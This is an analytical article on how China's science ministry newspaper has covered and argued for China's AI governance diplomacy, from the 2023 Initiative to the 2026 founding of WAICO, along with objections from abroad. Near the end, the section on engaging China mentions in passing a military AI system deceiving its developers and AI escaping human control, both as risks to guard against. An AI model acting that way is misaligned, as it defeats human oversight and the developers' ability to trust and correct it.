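# Science and Technology Daily on China's Global AI Governance Initiative and AI Diplomacy

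## The newspaper and the agreements it covers

Science and Technology Daily (科技日报, *Keji Ribao*) is the official newspaper of China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). It is published daily in Chinese in Beijing, with a separate English edition, and usually covers research, industry and science policy. Since October 2023 it has also reported on and argued for China's diplomacy on artificial intelligence, through which the government is trying to shape international rules for AI and give developing countries a larger part in making them. The main milestones so far are a Chinese statement of principles, a joint declaration at a British summit, a United Nations resolution, an action plan and, since July 2026, an international organisation based in Shanghai.

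### Who runs the newspaper

The newspaper first appeared on 1 January 1986 as 中国科技报 (roughly, *China Science and Technology News*) and took its present title a year later. In spring 1989 it was one of the few Chinese newspapers to cover the protests in Tiananmen Square, which suggests that it has not always kept close to the official line. By its thirtieth anniversary, however, the management described a more compliant role. In a message to readers in Science and Technology Daily (2016), it called the paper the main platform of Party and state for science publicity. It promised to follow the principle that politicians should run newspapers, an old Communist Party rule for the press, and to rely on and serve the authorities in charge of science.

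Wu Jing, the president of Science and Technology Daily, also belongs to the Party leading group of China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), along with the minister, Yin Hejun, and the vice-ministers. In a Chinese ministry, this small committee of senior Communist Party officials takes the main decisions. The ministry's *Leadership* page lists Wu among nine people who make up or oversee its top rank. The newspaper's administrative category is less clear, because the ministry's *Affiliated Agencies* page, which includes bodies such as the logistics centre and the fusion energy office, omits it. Still, Wu's two positions are enough, for most purposes, to establish that the ministry supervises the paper.

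On 1 January 2026 Xi Jinping, China's president and the Party's general secretary, sent the staff a letter for the paper's fortieth anniversary. According to Xinhua's *Xi Congratulates Science and Technology Daily on Its 40th Anniversary* (2026), he praised the paper for promoting the Party's theories, interpreting science policy, reporting achievements and popularising knowledge. He also asked the staff to tell the story of Chinese innovation well, reflect the voices of people who work in science and technology, and help the country become strong and self-reliant in both. Xinhua's account contains nothing about AI or foreign affairs.

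Science and Technology Daily's *Celebration Held to Mark S&T Daily Milestone* (2026) reports that Yin read the letter aloud at a ceremony in Beijing the same day and urged the paper to raise public confidence in innovation and extend its reach and influence. Wu promised to carry out the spirit of the letter, uphold the truth and stay committed to facts. In the newspaper's own account, none of the speakers discussed what staff should do when facts reflect badly on Chinese innovation.

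The English edition has its own numbering. The issue of Science and Technology Daily (2026) for the weekend of 3–4 January is volume 6, number 223, or a little under one issue a week since about 2021. The edition's articles also appear on the newspaper's website and are not always direct translations of the Chinese.

### Whose voice an article carries

Chinese newspapers signal an article's authority partly through its byline. A commentator article (评论员文章) states the newspaper's institutional position and is signed "commentator of this newspaper" instead of with a person's name. Science and Technology Daily published one, *让人工智能更好服务全球发展、增进人类福祉* (2026), on 18 July, about a speech Xi had given in Shanghai the day before.

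The English edition ran the same article on 19 July as Science and Technology Daily's *Steering AI to Better Serve Global Development and Enhance Human Well-being* (2026). It replaced the commentator's signature with "Staff Reporters" and placed the article under News, so a foreign reader could easily take the newspaper's official opinion for a news story. The editors also made small changes to the text, such as adding a five-year period for the 5,000 training places China will provide for developing countries, which have no time limit in the Chinese version.

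A staff report carries the names of the reporters, who answer for its facts and quotations. *China's Vision Shines in Global AI Governance* (Wang and Cui, 2026), published on 18 July, quotes a law professor, the chairman of the technology company Alibaba and the UN secretary-general's technology envoy. As its title indicates, a bylined report may still share the government's position. The newspaper also has a signed opinion column, 创新谈 ("Talking Innovation"), whose views formally belong to the named writer. It also prints digests of statements from the foreign press, but its editors choose the outlets and statements, and a reader who sees only the digest cannot check what they left out.

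The last common form is the reprint from Xinhua, the state news agency. Other Chinese media generally repeat Xinhua's wording on the acts of national leaders. The newspaper used a Xinhua report even for news about itself. Its English website credited Xinhua for its 1 January 2026 item on Xi's anniversary letter.

### The agreements in order

The five texts differ a good deal in legal weight. China issued two alone and joined other governments in the other three. Only the last text creates an organisation.

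Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a summit for the countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Foreign Ministry published the text, a unilateral statement that offers suggestions to other governments and has no signatories. People's Daily (2024), the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee, described the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, as a step in carrying out the initiative.

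The eleven proposals in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, can be grouped fairly naturally under development, security and governance, the document's last three words. On development, China asks for equal rights to build and use AI whatever a country's size or social system, and for open-source release of the technology. It opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, presumably referring to American limits on chip exports. On security, it calls for testing according to levels of risk, lasting human control over AI, action against misuse by terrorists and criminals, and prudence in military use. The governance proposals would give developing countries a stronger voice and support discussions, within the UN framework, of an international institution for AI.

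**The Bletchley Declaration (November 2023).** Two weeks later, the British government held its AI Safety Summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park in England. According to the law firm White & Case, the hosts defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to the Declaration on 1 November. It is a political statement without legal force. The signatories committed to identifying the shared risks of frontier AI, building a common scientific understanding of them, and developing domestic policies to address them.

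MOST led China's delegation, which was headed by its vice-minister Wu Zhaohui, according to Xing's *China takes safety initiative at AI summit in England* (2023). Wu spoke at the opening session. *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), from Hong Kong's public broadcaster RTHK, reported that he told the summit China would work with Western governments to manage the risk. The delegation also called for more representation for developing countries, which Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* emphasized but which was not the hosts' main concern.

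**The capacity-building resolution (July 2024).** On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus, without a vote, a resolution that China had proposed on international cooperation in AI capacity building. Capacity building means helping countries gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to use and govern AI. It aims to narrow the AI divide, the gap between countries that can build and use the technology and those that cannot. Such resolutions are recommendations and do not oblige any government to pay for data centres or training courses. The Foreign Ministry led China's work on the resolution through the country's mission to the UN in New York.

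China followed the resolution the same year with an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. China Daily's *Cooperation makes AI public good for world* (2025) presented the plan's practical measures as a way to put the Initiative into effect. This plan is easy to confuse with the broader one that came out a year later.

**The Global AI Governance Action Plan (July 2025).** China released this 13-point plan at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. Like the Initiative, it is a Chinese document with no signatories, but it covers practical matters in more detail: computing infrastructure, data supply, energy use, technical standards, safety, and training for developing countries. Premier Li Qiang, the head of China's cabinet, was the leading figure, rather than any one ministry. *Global cooperation key to regulating AI* (2025) summarised his speech on 26 July, in which he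 warned that without coordination AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation.

**The World AI Cooperation Organization (July 2026).** That proposal became WAICO. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed for China. *成立世界人工智能合作组织协定签署仪式在上海举行* (Feng and Tang, 2026), Xinhua's report of the ceremony, lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the other founders. Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its task is to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction. An agreement between states to found an organisation is a treaty, so this one belongs to a different legal class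 from the four earlier texts.

Xi announced the new body the next day at the opening of that year's WAIC. Ng and Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, that he called there for AI development and governance to be a global effort. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also attended. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative. At the same time, China offered the 5,000 training places and centres for applying AI with six regional and political groupings, which Science and Technology Daily listed as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS.

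### What "MOST-aligned" means

MOST, which publishes the newspaper, led on one of these five occasions, at Bletchley. The Foreign Ministry handled the text of the Initiative, the resolution and the WAICO signature, and the premier handled the Action Plan. Li Lecheng, the minister of industry and information technology, led China's delegation to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, as Wang and Cui noted in the newspaper. Li's ministry may have led there instead of MOST partly because a government reorganisation in 2023 had given it some of MOST's responsibilities for high-tech industry.

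Science and Technology Daily can correctly be called "MOST-aligned" if the phrase refers to its publisher and president. Its articles on AI diplomacy are not statements of MOST's own foreign policy or inside accounts of the negotiations. Its reporters mostly write about the work of other ministries and follow the central leadership's position on it.

Science and Technology Daily's *Steering AI for an Inclusive, Beneficial Future* (2026), a comment piece credited to "Staff Reporters", appeared on 16 July, in the week of the 2026 conference. It reads as a shortened version of a commentary published in People's Daily two days earlier, *校准智能向善航向，共筑普惠包容未来* (Huan Yu Ping, 2026). Huan Yu Ping is the name of a standing People's Daily column, not a person. Both articles open with the conference and its theme, then move to the question of how AI can become an international public good, followed by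 values, the UN and the AI divide. Whole sentences match, including the list of things that China opposes: AI as a tool of hegemony, monopolies on resources, and exclusive blocs. Science and Technology Daily's page does not credit People's Daily.

The two papers therefore count as one source for any claim that appears in both. The staff's changes were mostly cuts. Huan Yu Ping had accused "certain countries" of using governance to protect their competitive advantage, contrasted an "oil" way of thinking about data and computing power with a "water-flow" one, and cited the World Bank on how few of the world's top supercomputers are in poorer countries. The English version omits all three points, which makes it milder and vaguer than the article Chinese readers had seen in People's Daily.

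## The newspaper's case for China's AI diplomacy

Science and Technology Daily began arguing for the Initiative about a week after Xi announced it. In 2023 it mostly relied on others to make the case, first a legal scholar at a conference and then the Western press. By July 2026 its own writers were making the case directly and could point to a new organisation.

### 2023: a Chinese solution and a British summit

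On 19 October 2023, the day after Xi's announcement, Chinese and Japanese scholars and executives met in Beijing for the digital economy session of the annual Beijing-Tokyo Forum. Science and Technology Daily's report on the session, *AI Governance Should Conform to Human Values* (2023), also went out abroad through PR Newswire, a press-release service. In the report, Gao Shaolin, a consultant at a legal AI research centre at Peking University, called the Initiative a Chinese solution for the development of AI.

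The Initiative takes up one paragraph of the Science and Technology Daily article, and the rest is a fairly ordinary conference report. Toshio Iwamoto of the Japanese technology company NTT Data worried about misinformation and lost jobs. Liu Song of PingCAP, a Chinese software company, replied that people who have mastered AI will replace those who have not. The newspaper later made a similar argument about the AI divide, but applied it to countries instead of workers. It also kept using Gao's phrase "Chinese solution" (中国方案), which appears in nearly everything its writers published on the subject in the summer of 2026.

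On 9 November, Science and Technology Daily ran a longer article on the Bletchley summit, *AI Global Summit: China's Presence Broadly Hailed* (2023), built mainly from quotations in the Western press. The headline stretches its source by moving the praise from the summit to China. Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, had written that the summit was "broadly hailed as a diplomatic success", partly because it brought senior Chinese and American officials together.

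The quotations further down support the headline better. Michelle Donelan, the British science minister, called China's decision to attend a "massive" gesture. Elon Musk said that the meeting would be "pointless" without China. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, said of the largest catastrophic risks that "we need to have China on board". All three meant that an agreement on AI safety is of little use if one of the main AI powers stays outside it, and none was praising Chinese policy. A reader can accept their argument without thinking highly of the Initiative.

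The newspaper also printed a doubt about the Declaration from Paul Teather, who runs the research firm AMPLYFI. He said that concrete policies and accountability measures had to follow quickly. The article also covers the French government's defence of open-source AI on grounds of transparency and democratic control, which the newspaper would later use to defend Chinese models. Its sentence saying that the Chinese delegation wanted more representation for developing countries is almost identical to one in Xinhua's report from the summit. The article closes with the Initiative, which it calls a "constructive approach" to concerns that all countries share.

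### 2024 and 2025: from the UN to Shanghai

The UN resolution supported the newspaper's case better than favourable quotations did, because other governments had put their names to a Chinese text. Li Linxu (2024) reported in *UN Adopts China's Resolution on AI Cooperation* that more than 140 countries had co-sponsored it. Li also wrote that the resolution embodied the core principles of the Initiative and of the Global Development Initiative, Xi's 2021 proposal on international development. On that reading, the whole General Assembly had endorsed ideas that China first proposed alone.

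According to Li, the resolution encourages governments to exchange policies and knowledge, train staff, do research together, give technical assistance and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms". It also calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment and a central, coordinating role for the UN. The article cites only Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry. It reports that other countries supported the resolution, but not what any of them hoped to get from it.

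In August 2025, Science and Technology Daily's English edition covered the Action Plan in *China's AI Solutions for Better World* (2025). The staff reporters gave at least as much space to the Shanghai exhibition, which featured about 800 companies and a robot that repairs high-voltage power lines, as to the diplomacy. They summarised most of the plan's themes in two paragraphs but omitted safety. They also quoted Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, who called China's proposal for a global AI organisation a response to the wishes of the Global South and "another international public good" from China.

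The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls AI itself a public good, while in the newspaper's 2026 coverage Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, uses the term for technology that open-source models have spread. Economists define a public good more narrowly, as one that nobody can be shut out of and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A model that anyone may download comes fairly close to meeting that definition, but a place in a training program does not, since only one person can fill it.

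Later the same month, the newspaper printed a comment, *Open-source AI Path to Inclusiveness*, that linked the Action Plan to Chinese open models. The newspaper credited Alibaba's Qwen models with over 400 million downloads and more than 140,000 models that other developers had built from them. The comment's best example of use abroad came from Myanmar. After an earthquake struck there on 28 March 2025, developers took seven hours to build a system on DeepSeek, another Chinese model, that translated between Chinese, Burmese and English for rescue teams.

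Another article on the same newspaper page quoted Kevin Xu, the founder of an American hedge fund, who had told the New York Times that open source provides "technological soft power" and is technology's equivalent of the Hollywood film or the Big Mac. The editors seem to have taken this as a compliment. A government might also give models away to gain soft power, which has little to do with generosity, though it can easily have both motives.

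### Summer 2026: the case in full

The newspaper made its case most fully in the weeks around the signing of the WAICO agreement. On 17 June 2026 the Chinese government published a white paper on global governance that covered AI along with climate, food, terrorism and other subjects. On AI, Liu Yuanyuan's report for Science and Technology Daily relied mostly on Zhou Haibing, a deputy head of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency. Zhou said China wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI and rejected closed development and technological monopoly. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, said at the same event that new fields called for new mechanisms to fill gaps in the rules. The two positions are consistent only if the new mechanisms support the UN, a condition that matters a good deal for WAICO.

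A month later, on the opening day of that year's WAIC, Science and Technology Daily ran a long feature by Cui Shuang. Cui argued that China shares its technology, regulates it well at home and works through multilateral bodies abroad. The feature presented China's domestic record on regulation as a reason to listen to China on international rules. Cui listed the country's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, its rules on deepfakes, generative AI and facial recognition, and a new regulation on human-like chat services that had taken effect two days earlier. Cui wrote that together they gave other countries a model to learn from.

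Liu reported the same day for Science and Technology Daily on the AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan, which the planning agency had issued with other departments. This plan is separate from the 2025 Action Plan, and its eight programmes cover data, computing power, open source, applications, training, standards, security and ethics. The data programme would set up secure spaces for moving data across borders, and the computing programme would offer affordable services to developing countries. Liu gives no budget or deadline for any of the programmes.

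The commentator article of 18 July is grander in tone. In it, Science and Technology Daily presented AI as a successor to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and asked how people should live with machines that have begun to think. It also cited a 1 July report in which the UN's scientific panel on AI urged governments to act soon. This is one of the article's better points, because it shows that Beijing is not alone in calling for stronger governance.

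Mao Li made the most forceful case in a signed column in Science and Technology Daily on 20 July. Mao called WAICO a milestone for the world and for China, which now helps to shape international rules instead of just accepting them. The English version, Science and Technology Daily's *WAICO* (2026), appeared online a day before the Chinese one and was credited to "Staff Reporters" instead of Mao.

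### The argument they share

No single article sets out the whole argument, but the pieces fit together without much forcing:

1. AI will affect every country, and no country can deal with the consequences alone.
2. The rules for it are fragmented, and most developing countries had no part in making them.
3. The UN, where nearly every country has a seat, should therefore lead.
4. A seat is of limited use to a country without computing power, skilled people or affordable models, and China offers all of these.
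5. Exclusive blocs and technology barriers stand in the way, so governments should reject them and work through open bodies such as WAICO.

Few people would dispute the opening claim. The claim about exclusion depends heavily on a number that the English and Chinese versions of Mao's column use differently. The English version cites a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, which found that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The Chinese version names no source and describes 118 countries as "almost completely" shut out of discussions on AI governance as late as 2025. That is a much bigger claim, and it is hard to square with Li's report that the entire General Assembly had adopted a resolution on the subject in 2024. The argument is stronger with the English wording, because countries can have a voice at the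 UN and still be missing from the smaller groups where richer states settle much of the detail.

The step from the UN to WAICO needs more explanation, because WAICO is a separate organisation. Science and Technology Daily carried a Xinhua report on 19 July that partly explains it. WAICO would put capacity building first, match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and support the UN's own agreements on digital cooperation and development. Members would remain free to work with anyone else, and joining would place no "unnecessary" restrictions on their AI development. These terms make WAICO easy to join and less of a rival to the UN, but they also make it less able to reduce the fragmentation of AI rules, because it would require little of its members.

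The newspaper's best material is about practical help. Cui reported that Chinese open-source models made up 17.1 percent of global downloads over the past year, the largest share of any country, and described Chinese systems used in Thai mines, on Brazil's power grid and on South African railways. Mao also cited a supercomputing centre that China helped build in Zimbabwe, as well as MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system now used in more than 40 countries. A year earlier, the newspaper had reported donations of a version of MAZU to just two countries, Djibouti and Mongolia.

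Open models help poorer countries because local engineers can run them on their own machines and adapt them. A Kenyan researcher says in *Jointly Advancing AI for Shared Prosperity* (Qi, 2026), a digest of foreign press reports, that African teams can install the models locally and build what their own countries need. Mao's column says in both languages that WAICO will give Chinese technology an institutional route into the Global South. That would make the organisation a channel for Chinese products as well as a place to discuss rules. Mao apparently saw no conflict between the two, though a government worried about relying on a single supplier might.

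The complaint about blocs goes back to the Initiative itself. IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a short notice from an association of privacy professionals, quotes the Initiative's opposition to "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups". Mao's column repeats this almost exactly, promising a platform that draws no lines by ideology and sets no barriers by technical ability. The commentator article more broadly rejects zero-sum thinking. None of the 2026 articles names the United States. This keeps the tone diplomatic, but it also lets the writers avoid describing any particular barrier or responding to its supporters' reasons for it.

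### From guest to founder

Mao said the main change since 2023 is that China has moved from promoting ideas to building platforms and institutions. The newspaper's coverage supports this. In October 2023 it reported a statement of principles and a scholar's praise for it. By July 2026 it was reporting a signed treaty, a plan with eight programmes and 5,000 promised training places.

However, the English edition's version of the Science and Technology Daily commentator article was slightly premature in describing WAICO as "officially established" in Shanghai. A Xinhua report that the newspaper carried the same day called the signing important progress towards an organisation that the founding members still had to set up and get running.

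China's role also changed, from a guest at Bletchley to the host and a founder in Shanghai. The newspaper's evidence of China's importance at Bletchley was that the hosts and other Western figures were glad it attended. The foreign sources changed too. The 2023 article drew on Sifted, CNBC, Politico Europe and Euronews, while Qi quoted newspapers from Nigeria, Mexico, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan and Cuba. Qi also cited NBC News, but for a survey about whether people see China as a reliable partner. The earlier selection suited an argument about safety and the later one an argument about the Global South, though two digests are a small sample, and European reporters had more reason to cover a summit in England than a conference in Shanghai.

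The reasons for including China also changed. In the Bletchley article, Jourová wanted China included because of catastrophic risk, and the article explained what frontier AI was and why it worried people. Cui's 2026 feature names privacy and algorithmic bias as examples of risk, but spends far more space on what AI can do for developing countries. Safety still appears in the coverage, but it is no longer the main argument for listening to China. Zhou spoke in June of cooperation between regulators to prevent risks, and the commentator article repeated Xi's call to keep AI secure and controllable.

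The newspaper's 2026 lists of China's contributions to AI governance omit the Bletchley Declaration, which China joined and the newspaper had celebrated. Four articles from that year include such a list: Liu's report on the white paper, Cui's feature, the commentator article and Mao's column. All four lists include the Initiative, the 2024 capacity-building plan and WAICO. Two include the UN resolution, and only Cui's includes the 2025 Action Plan.

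The omission of the Bletchley Declaration may not mean much. The lists are short and selective, and three of them leave out even the Action Plan, which China wrote itself. They record what China launched or led, and Bletchley was a British project. Still, the omission helps the argument. Mao wrote that China used to accept international rules passively and that existing frameworks mostly serve developed countries. Mentioning the declaration would complicate both points, since it was drafted around a British agenda, yet China joined willingly and the hosts welcomed China's participation.

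### What the English edition leaves out

Cui's feature of 17 July appeared in English a day later, with Wang Xiaoxia as co-author. The English version keeps the three-part structure and most of the examples but is much shorter. It omits all four statements by Xi that Cui used to introduce and organise the Chinese text.

Three of the statements would have caused no difficulty abroad. Xi said that AI should benefit people in every country, that it should be an international public good, and that governments should coordinate their strategies, rules and standards to reach a widely accepted global framework. The other statement, early in the section on regulation, is about China's own position. Xi called for better supervision of AI and for China to "firmly hold the initiative" (牢牢掌握……主动权) in developing and governing it. "Initiative" here means the upper hand, the freedom to act first and make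 others respond, and is unrelated to the "Initiative" in the title of the 2023 document.

The sentence refers at least partly to regulation within China, since a list of Chinese laws follows it. Wang and Cui begin the same section with the risks of AI in daily life and then turn directly to the laws. But the sentence covers development as well as governance, and it is the only place in the feature where AI looks like a contest in which China intends to keep an advantage.

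The cut may have been routine shortening, since the English version also drops the Brazilian example, the size of China's AI industry and the new rules on chat services, none of which is sensitive. The English edition does not avoid Xi as a matter of policy either, since its version of the commentator article, published a day later, is largely about his speech. Whatever the reason for the cut, someone who reads only English sees the newspaper's case for sharing AI without the sentence that puts it next to China's wish to stay ahead.

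## Objections from abroad and the case for working with China

Many foreign specialists assume that China wants an advantage in AI, and they interpret its diplomacy in that light. They criticise the policy that Science and Technology Daily defends, not the newspaper itself. Some reject most of the programme, while others distrust parts of it but still want China included in international talks, because the worst accidents and misuses of AI would cross borders.

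### Influence and exports

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China put this objection most concisely in the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford University project, which collected specialists' responses to Xi's speech at the 2026 WAIC. Schaefer called WAICO an attempt to compete with the United States over AI governance and "a pathway for pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack". A stack is everything a country needs to run AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Once a ministry or power company has built its systems on one supplier's stack, switching is expensive, so an early sale can give the supplier lasting influence. Schaefer saw the popularity of Chinese open models as a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to create such dependence on China, particularly because there are few cheap, open American alternatives.

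Schaefer was less sure that the plan would work. China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies had not gone especially well, and Schaefer wanted to see a broader range of countries sign up. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* also noted that record but took a harsher view. China already exports 5G equipment, drones and smart cars around the world, and the article concluded that "Democracies cannot afford for it to succeed similarly with AI."

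China's AI models also help its diplomacy. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model just before the conference opened, and Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argued that Beijing's bid to lead on governance would gain little support without such models. The newspaper presents the models as evidence of China's openness, while these critics see them as the source of its leverage.

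The US government's response to WAICO has been indirect. According to The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, the State Department drafted a letter warning the 35 countries that had signed its AI Opportunity Statement against "duplicative initiatives", adding that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft did not mention China or WAICO, and the department had not sent it by mid-August 2026.

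Washington is in a weak position to object to exports as such, because it is selling its own AI abroad. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), who directs the White House science office, offered developing countries loans to buy American AI and volunteers to help install it. He promised that buyers would own what American companies built for them and that the United States was not seeking to lock them in. However, CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the executive order behind the export programme aims for worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and governance models. The objection carries more weight from independent analysts such as Schaefer.

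Chinese officials reply that all parties are welcome to join WAICO, as Wang Yi, the foreign minister, said in June 2026 (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). Chinese scholars go further, arguing that poorer countries already depend on the West. In *Advancing global AI governance through joint endeavors* (2025), Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai shared the newspaper's complaint about technological monopolies and called the result "algorithmic dependency and digital colonialism". Jiang also wrote that cheap open models such as DeepSeek-R1 help to narrow the gap.

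A Chinese-language report from Fudan University comes closer to conceding the critics' point. It argues that cooperation must go beyond equipment sales, platform access and short training courses, and must not create a new technological dependence. Partners should end up with their own computing infrastructure, trained staff, safety-testing tools and models for languages that the big developers neglect. This answers the critics better than denying the alleged motive, because outsiders can check whether China meets the standard.

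Jiang's own examples show how hard that could be. One is a national AI system in Malaysia that runs DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips. Jiang presents it as help with infrastructure, but it also looks a lot like what Schaefer describes. The Malaysians can keep running an open model whatever its maker does, but they will still depend on a supplier for more chips.

### Sovereignty and control of information

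China's texts ask governments to respect one another's choices about AI. Critics object that this also protects a government that uses AI to censor or watch its own citizens, because any foreign complaint then counts as interference.

Even supporters of engagement share part of this worry. Singer (2024) noted in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* that Chinese law requires AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values", which conflicts with Britain's commitment to free expression. Alvin Wang Graylin, an Asia Society fellow who attended the 2026 WAIC, wrote in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that contacts close to Chinese regulators understood "safety" mainly as security and control of information. In practice this includes keeping AI systems away from politically sensitive subjects. Graylin also set out the sceptics' view that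 a government that endorses China's safety agenda may help to legitimise its content rules.

The vocabulary of Chinese AI policy makes it easy for foreign governments to endorse more than they intend. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, explained in the DigiChina forum that "controllability", a common term in Chinese AI policy, can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A foreign minister who signs a statement in favour of controllable AI might be thinking only of preventing AI systems from escaping human control.

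The other complaint is about surveillance. Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher, said in Henshall's *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (2023) that China used its advanced computer vision for surveillance at home, which he called "somewhat counter to the values that they sign up to" abroad. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026), the US government accused Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

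Xi had said in Shanghai that AI should not undermine the cultural uniqueness of other nations. Taiwan is developing a language model with its own government data, its ethnic minority languages and traditional Chinese characters, partly to avoid relying on models from the mainland. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that. Costigan's point is that Beijing puts its political preferences before its promises about diversity. Beijing would presumably answer that Taiwan is not another nation, which would only strengthen that point.

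The Chinese government replies that the choice belongs to each country. In a position paper for a UN meeting on cybersecurity in July 2026, quoted by ChinaTechNews, it wrote that countries "should respect each other's digital sovereignty" and may choose their own paths of technological development. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing makes a similar argument in *China's vision for global AI governance* (Xiao, 2026). Xiao finds it understandable that countries regulate AI according to their own political systems and legal traditions, and warns that governance should not become a tool for containing a rival's technology.

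The reply works reasonably well against the suspicion that China wants to impose its system on others. It does little for citizens whose own government censors them, because the right to choose belongs to states. *From innovation to deployment* similarly criticizes China's promises of inclusivity as state-centric and short on operational substance.

American officials also appeal to sovereignty. Kratsios told the Indian summit that "real AI sovereignty" meant owning the best technology and using it for one's own people. He also promised models "without embedded political orthodoxies", probably a dig at Chinese ones. Governments in Africa and South-East Asia therefore hear American and Chinese officials make similar appeals to sovereignty while promoting different products.

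### Slow or restrictive rules from the UN

The United States objects to global governance of AI, whoever proposes it. Kratsios told a UN debate in September 2025 that Washington rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Axios (2025). In New Delhi five months later, he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

Kratsios argues that rules should be local because needs differ from place to place. In his view, global bodies add bureaucracy, and when they focus on speculative dangers they slow competition, protect leading companies and keep poorer countries out of the AI economy. He thinks they may even make tyranny more likely by centralising control in the name of safety. He complained that the UN's Global Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear" and described joining international efforts as either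 "purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

That choice is too narrow, as another American official has suggested. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in June 2026 that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he also saw potential benefits in coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, though the administration had not decided how to proceed. Such agreements would be more than symbolic and would require little sacrifice.

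The charge of fearfulness also fits non-government groups better than it fits governments. The UN received more than 1,500 submissions before the dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. According to Graylin, most non-government groups put safety first, but governments gave priority to capacity building, which is roughly what Kratsios was offering them. This difference suggests that agreement on binding rules would be slow.

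Chinese officials answer by affirming the UN's role. At a briefing by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) on 17 July, a reporter asked how WAICO related to the UN's own work on AI. The spokesman, Lin Jian, replied that China had always favoured governing AI within the UN framework, according to a translation carried by the investor service Webull. This reply addresses the fear of a rival institution but not the American objection, which is to the UN framework itself.

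Xiao's reply is more useful. Xiao argues that if every country writes its own rules, companies face conflicting standards and have to prove their compliance repeatedly, so some common governance could save developers work. Jiang makes the same case by pointing out that the United States is deregulating while the European Union relies on binding law, and that their standards don't fit together easily. Neither scholar explains how nearly 200 governments would agree on common rules before the technology had changed.

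### The invitation to Bletchley

One can support including China without liking its programme. When Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, invited China to the 2023 summit, his predecessor Liz Truss criticised the decision. Sunak said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers, which was much the same reason the Western figures quoted by the newspaper gave. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, agreed.

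Robert Trager, an Oxford specialist in AI governance, cited the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed it while remaining enemies, so hostile powers can cooperate on a shared danger without repairing the rest of their relationship. Trager also doubted that American controls on chip exports would be enough to govern AI.

Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought this too hopeful. American diplomats had told Drexel that China "chronically subordinates" common problems such as climate change and biological risks to its wider contest with the United States. Drexel suspected that joining the safety discussion might only give Beijing time to develop its own AI, but conceded that Washington had itself declared "something close to economic war" through its chip controls. If Drexel is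 right, the weakness of Trager's precedent is that the two countries may be unable to keep the shared danger separate from the rest of their rivalry.

A year later, Singer called the invitation "politically challenging but ultimately correct" and tried to define a subject narrow enough to discuss despite the rivalry. Neither government wants terrorists to build a biological weapon with AI, or an AI system in its own armed forces to deceive its developers. Drawing on a statement by Chinese and Western scientists, Singer proposed emergency arrangements between safety authorities, a framework to stop development of models above certain levels of risk, and independent research into how to check developers' safety claims. Singer would exclude content rules and have Britain vet technical exchanges in case they improved Chinese capabilities.

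### Engagement without trust

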